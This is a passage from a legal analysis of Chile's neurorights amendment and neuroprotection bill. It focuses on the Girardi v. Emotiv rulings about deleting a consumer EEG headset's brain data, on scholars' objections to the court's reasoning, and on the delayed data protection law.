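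The same article nevertheless repeats the warnings about anaesthesia and locked-in patients. It defends them partly by noting that the bill refers to Law 20.584, which had already hindered research. That is true, but that law's restrictions apply to brain research with or without the bill.

Two concerns about the revised bill remain. The Institute of Public Health could prohibit the extraction of data without explicit consent, and the summary by Ruiz and colleagues does not limit that power to commercial products. It could therefore apply to any interface for a patient who cannot yet communicate. A sensible regulator would be unlikely to use it against a hospital, but the ethics committees of 2012 are a reason not to rely on that, and Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence exempting medical care. The University of Chile thesis *Neuroderecho analisis de la ley no 21383 boletin no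 13827* notes that the bill would also amend Law 20.584 and Law 20.120 on scientific research, so the ordinary consent rules might change too.

The original ban has meanwhile spread abroad, despite Fins's advice. In May 2023 Parlatino, a body of Latin American and Caribbean legislatures, approved a model law on neurorights for its members to adapt. It contains versions of all five proposed rights and a prohibition worded almost identically to Chile's 2020 Article 3, with the phrase "even in medical circumstances". Borbón, in *What a NeuroRights legislation should not look like* (2025), objects that under this clause doctors could not treat someone who arrives unconscious after a car accident. This is somewhat overstated, because the clause covers only interventions in the brain, but it could harm a patient with a head injury. Borbón also found that the model law's annex relies heavily on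 internet sources, including Wikipedia, recordings of the Chilean Senate and lectures by Yuste.

### The reply from Cornejo-Plaza

Isabel Cornejo-Plaza, a legal scholar at the Universidad Autónoma de Chile, answers the doctors and Fins. She concludes that neurorights legislation protects people and does not harm mental health research, mainly because health legislation governs such research and the neurorights law does not interfere with it. In her view, researchers who want to study patients unable to consent should seek a further reform of Article 28 rather than a change to the constitution.

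She thinks consumer law is the area that changes. Without regulation, people who buy brain devices for non-medical purposes face safety and privacy risks and misleading information about what the devices do. She would regulate every device that modulates the brain as a medical device, whatever its advertised purpose, as the European Commission has proposed. She also rejects the idea that a biased group of academics wrote the Chilean reform without criticism, and points out that the organisers invited her because she disagreed.

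Her division between medicine and commerce matches the later version of the bill and answers most of the doctors' examples well, but it does not address the 2020 version, which expressly covered medicine. Her finding of no harm is based on a review of published arguments and a reading of the laws, not on any measurement, so it cannot rule out that ethics committees will again be more cautious than the law requires. She also counts the ban on using neural data without consent as an advance, though that ban depends on a bill that Congress has not passed.

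Neither Fins nor the Chilean doctors point to a treatment or study that the amendment has stopped. The committees in the hantavirus case acted under the patients' rights law. The amendment's clearest documented effect concerns a consumer product. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* recounts that in 2023 the Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete the brain data it held on Girardi.

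Ruiz and colleagues ask whether that ruling is a "fateful omen" for medical and scientific neurotechnology. They have some reason to ask, because the court applied research-consent law to a company that sells to consumers. Their trial numbers end in 2019, two years before the amendment, so they cannot settle the question. A new count would help, but Congress rewrote Article 28 the same year it amended the constitution, so it would be hard to tell which change had caused any fall in trials.

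## What the Emotiv case showed

Chile's Supreme Court first discussed the amendment in Girardi v. Emotiv, and supporters of neurorights treat the ruling as proof that the amendment works. Girardi brought the case himself, as a customer of Emotiv, a San Francisco company that makes portable EEG equipment.

### The headset and the lawsuit

Girardi ordered an Insight, a wireless EEG headband, from Emotiv's website and received it on 21 March 2022. To use it, he opened an account on the company's cloud and accepted its terms, then installed its software and accepted the terms again. He used the free licence, which, unlike the paid "PRO" version, did not let him export his own recordings. He recorded his brain activity, and Emotiv stored all the recordings on its cloud.

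He then filed a protection action. According to the court's summary of his complaint (Corte Suprema de Chile, 2023), he argued that the storage exposed him to hacking, re-identification, surveillance and the sale or reuse of his data for purposes he had not agreed to. He also objected that Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after a user closed the account, which he said breached the right to deletion in Law 19.628, the data protection statute. He invoked the constitutional guarantees of integrity, private life, freedom of conscience and property. He wanted the courts to make Emotiv change its privacy policy for Chilean users, stop selling the Insight in Chile until it did, and delete his data.

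Emotiv answered that it had done nothing illegal and that Girardi was misusing the procedure. It described the Insight as a non-invasive device for self-quantification and field research, not sold for medical purposes. (Belisario and colleagues report this as a device for cars, apparently because the Spanish words for "self-quantification" and "car" look alike.) Emotiv said that Girardi had expressly consented to the processing of his personal and brain data, and that the risks he listed were hypothetical and common to any platform handling personal data. It added that he could have withdrawn his consent at any time, but that it had no record of a request and he had not answered its emails about this.

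Emotiv said that it fully anonymised and encrypted the research data and stored them separately from users' personal data. Law 19.628 does not cover "statistical" data, which nobody can link to an identifiable person, so Emotiv considered itself free to keep the research data.

### Two rulings

The Santiago Court of Appeals heard the case first and asked the authorities for reports. The Institute of Public Health replied that the Insight needed neither an authorisation for sale nor an entry in the health register, and the Ministry of Health agreed. The customs service said the device did need an import document called a customs destination certificate, and that it had found none.

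Pino Pino (2025), in *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre "neuroderechos"*, summarises the appeal court's judgment of 24 May 2023. The judges treated the case as a dispute about a sale and personal data. They found that Girardi had consented at every stage, that Emotiv's policies complied with Law 19.628, and that he had shown only abstract risks, whereas a protection action requires a real and present threat to the person who sues. They dismissed the action but, because Emotiv was willing to delete his data, ordered it to do so within 15 days.

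The Supreme Court reversed this decision on 9 August 2023 (Rol 105.065-2023). It started from the amendment, which it called a "direct mandate of protection", and from international declarations on science and human rights. It then turned to Law 20.120, on scientific research in human beings, which requires researchers to obtain prior, express, free and informed consent. The court reasoned that Emotiv's argument about anonymised data did not address the prior question of whether Girardi had agreed to any research. In its view, a customer who accepts a product's terms has not tacitly agreed to be a research subject, and the company needs specific consent that states the purpose of the research.

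The court added that brain activity used to be wholly private, and that the competent authority must therefore examine this kind of technology before companies may sell it in Chile. It found violations of Article 19, number 1, on physical and psychic integrity, and number 4, on privacy, because Emotiv had marketed the Insight without all the relevant authorisations and without an evaluation by the health authority. Stanford Law School's commentary, which follows the judiciary's official summary, also describes the storage of the data as a violation, but the judges did not describe it that way in their finding.

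The court's orders were modest. It ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the Insight headset. It also ordered the Institute of Public Health and the customs authority to use their existing powers to evaluate the headset, so that its sale and data handling would comply with the law. It did not order Emotiv to change its privacy policy or stop selling the headset. Of his three specific requests, Girardi won only the deletion, which the lower court had already granted.

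### Objections to the reasoning

Belisario and colleagues think the Supreme Court chose the wrong statute. The case was about a company holding a customer's data, which Law 19.628 covers, and that law already provides for deletion. Law 20.120 protects research subjects and is stricter. Its consent rules are hard to apply to a headset company because they require a document signed by the participant, the director of the research and the director of the centre where it takes place, who acts as the certifying witness. Someone recording at home with a headband has no such centre. The court did not explain how Emotiv should comply, and medical researchers have their own reasons to worry about stricter consent rules.

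However, the court had a better reason for its choice than these critics acknowledge. Emotiv said that it kept data for scientific research, and it argued that Law 19.628 stopped applying once it had anonymised the data. If that is correct, data protection law did not cover the research copies, and a rule about research consent was the obvious one to apply to them. The court could have applied both laws, using Law 19.628 for the recordings in Girardi's account and Law 20.120 for the research copies.

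Belisario and colleagues make a stronger criticism when they say that the court never decided whether neural data are personal or sensitive data. Critics of the amendment such as Zaror Miralles and colleagues had argued that they are both. A ruling on this would have helped later headset users, whether or not the judges agreed with those critics.

The basis for the health authority's role is also unclear. The institute had told the courts that the Insight needed no authorisation from it, and the Supreme Court repeated this in its judgment. The court nevertheless faulted Emotiv for selling the device without an evaluation by the institute, and cited no rule that required one. The only document anyone had shown to be missing was the customs certificate. Belisario and colleagues observe that the court was anticipating the neuroprotection bill. This seems right, and the criticism is serious because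 a company cannot comply with a registration duty that Congress has not enacted.

### What defenders take from the ruling

*Protección de neuroderechos* (2023), a summary by the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, describes the case as the first of its kind that any court in the world has upheld. The Neurorights Foundation calls it a landmark ruling that "upheld neurorights". Pino Pino argues that the case is historic only because the judges mentioned neurorights and the amendment, and that they neither interpreted them nor used them in their reasoning. The word "neurorights", however, does not appear in the judgment.

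Pino Pino slightly overstates his case about the amendment. The judges quoted it in full and drew on it when they demanded that the state take special care with new technology, which led to their instruction to the health authority. But he is right that they did not interpret it. Its second sentence requires Congress to pass a law, and the court did not explain how that requirement creates a duty for a company.

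Carlos Amunátegui, a law professor at the Universidad Católica de Chile, has written the most substantial defence, in *Neurotecnologías y neuroderechos* (Amunátegui Perelló, 2025). He reads the amendment as establishing rights to the privacy of neural data and to cognitive liberty, meaning freedom from manipulation of the neural activity on which thought depends. To critics who call the text vague, he replies that it leaves the details to a law. He thinks the Emotiv case showed that Chile's data protection law does not protect neural data adequately. Even the European Union's regulation would fall short, in his view, because it would not treat information from the nervous system as especially sensitive when a company collects it outside medicine.

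The lower court's judgment gives him some support. Its judges applied Law 19.628 to Emotiv's policies and found nothing wrong. If they read the statute correctly, a company can keep a customer's brain recordings because the customer clicked twice, which is what Yuste had warned the senators about. But the Supreme Court struck out that part of the judgment and did not decide whether Emotiv had complied with Law 19.628, so the case does not show that the statute was inadequate. Amunátegui also writes that the Supreme Court gave neural data the status of sensitive data, whatever the context in which they were collected, but the court did not say this.

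Moreira and Vilaça (2026), in *Neurorights*, also conclude from the case that ordinary data protection law is not enough. They say the court emphasised the risks of re-identification, surveillance and commercial use, but those risks appear in the judgment only in the summary of Girardi's complaint.

Stanford Law School's commentary makes a narrower argument from the wording of the amendment, which protects both brain activity and information derived from it. The Insight's software turns the raw signal into performance metrics, detects facial expressions and recognises "mental commands". The constitutional text therefore covers not only the recording but also the scores and profiles that a company computes from it. The commentary accepts that ordinary privacy law could have supported the deletion order, but argues that the amendment gives derived information a constitutional status that privacy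 law does not.

This is a fair reading of the text, but it is easy to overestimate the difference. A stress score in Girardi's Emotiv account is information about an identifiable person, so Law 19.628 already covers it, as it does the recording. The amendment may add more when a company removes names from the data and builds products from the rest, because ordinary data protection law then no longer applies. The court did not consider scores or profiles, and the commentary concludes that their treatment remains a gray zone.

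### Was the case staged?

Belisario and colleagues argue that neurorights in Chile have served more as a political tool than as legal protection for citizens. They describe the lawsuit as a *mise en scène*, staged to legitimise the pending bill. They concede that it was effective, since Girardi won a favourable ruling and put neurorights on the international agenda.

The facts fit this description quite well. Girardi had sponsored both the amendment and the bill. He bought the device, accepted the terms twice and, by Emotiv's account, never asked the company to delete anything before going to court. This does not establish his motive, and people often bring test cases to find out what a new rule means.

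However, the staging made this a poor test. Emotiv was willing to delete the data, so the two sides hardly disagreed about the one remedy Girardi personally needed. If a user had sued after Emotiv refused to delete their data, the judges would have had to decide what kind of data it was and what the amendment adds.

Belisario and colleagues also argue that Girardi, as a doctor and former legislator, was not a vulnerable consumer, and that he went back on his decision to accept the contract. Pino Pino makes the same point with a civil law doctrine that stops people from contradicting their earlier conduct. These arguments are less persuasive, because Emotiv's policy allowed users to withdraw consent, and Law 20.120 lets research participants do so at any time without penalty. Medical training also does not turn a general acceptance of terms into specific consent to research.

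Who benefited from the ruling is relevant to the charge of political use. The deletion order protected only Girardi, so other Chilean users could benefit only from the court's instruction to the authorities.

### The health authority's answer

The Institute of Public Health reported on the Insight in March 2024 and issued a resolution on 31 May. According to Stanford Law School's commentary, the institute looked at the device's purpose and did not treat its recording of brain activity as decisive. Emotiv offers the Insight for research and personal use, not for diagnosis or treatment, so the institute concluded that it was not a medical device and fell outside its ordinary jurisdiction. The institute had told the Court of Appeals much the same before the ruling.

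The Supreme Court said that the competent authority must examine such devices before they are sold, but the authority to which it referred the Insight replied that it had no jurisdiction. Chileans can still sue, but a court acts after something has gone wrong and decides only the dispute before it. Cornejo-Plaza's proposal to treat every device that modulates the brain as a medical device would not obviously help either, because the Insight only records brain activity.

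The neuroprotection bill would fill the gap, and it is more active than Belisario and colleagues believed. The Senate has passed it, and in April 2026 a committee of the Chamber of Deputies heard presentations on it and scheduled a session with experts including Yuste. Belisario and colleagues would prefer technical guidelines and regulatory "sandboxes", which are limited schemes that the authorities can adjust as a technology develops. A sandbox would suit a Chilean start-up, but a foreign company that already sells online seems to have little reason to join one.

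### The same case without the amendment

One way to measure the amendment's contribution is to ask which orders would have followed from the same facts without it.

The deletion order would have been possible without the constitutional amendment. The Court of Appeals issued it while dismissing Girardi's action and, by Pino Pino's account, relied on contract law, Law 19.628 and the right to control one's personal data. The order depended on Emotiv's willingness, so it does not prove that a court would have compelled an unwilling company. But Law 19.628 contains a right to deletion, and people can enforce the constitutional right to data protection through a protection action. The research copies are a harder case because Emotiv said that nobody could link them to Girardi. The Supreme Court answered that argument with Law 20.120, which dates from 2006 and does not depend on the amendment.

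The instruction to the customs authority would survive too, since it rests on ordinary import rules.

The instruction to the health authority is the part of the ruling most likely to have been absent without the amendment. No existing rule required the evaluation, and the court justified it by citing the technology's novelty and the special concern for the brain that it found in the amendment. Judges could have reached the same result from the older guarantee of psychic integrity, but with less legal support. The amendment may also have made them readier to accept a complaint about risks that the lower court had found too abstract, though it did not guarantee this, since the lower court dismissed the case under the same constitution.

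Without the amendment, Girardi might well have lost the case and still had his data deleted. The amendment probably led to the finding that Emotiv had violated his rights, and to an evaluation that ended with the health authority repeating its earlier view. This supports the critics who say that existing law was enough for Girardi, but it does not show that existing law is enough for everyone, since the gap in supervision remains with or without the amendment.

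Law 21.719, the new data protection law, could change this result. It was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, and the data protection agency it creates should have been operating by 1 June. In August, Marusic reported in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (2026) that the agency did not yet exist and that associations of large companies were calling for a delay. In November, Congress approved a postponement to 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reported that the postponement was ready to become law by 19 November. Unless it was published after 1 December, the old rules still govern a case like Girardi's.

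When a Senate committee approved the idea of a delay in October, Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) described the proposal as leaving the law's substantive duties unchanged. It is less certain how much the law will protect neural data. Belisario and colleagues, who still refer to the reform as a bill, say it aims to bring Chile closer to European standards. If it follows the European model on sensitive data, Amunátegui's objection will also apply to it, and recordings from a consumer headset may count as personal data without receiving the strictest protection.

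The data protection agency may matter more than the classification. It could supervise how Emotiv handles Chileans' recordings, which the health authority says is not its own job, without each user having to go to court. But it would not check whether a headset is safe or measures what its maker claims, so part of the gap would remain even after October 2027.
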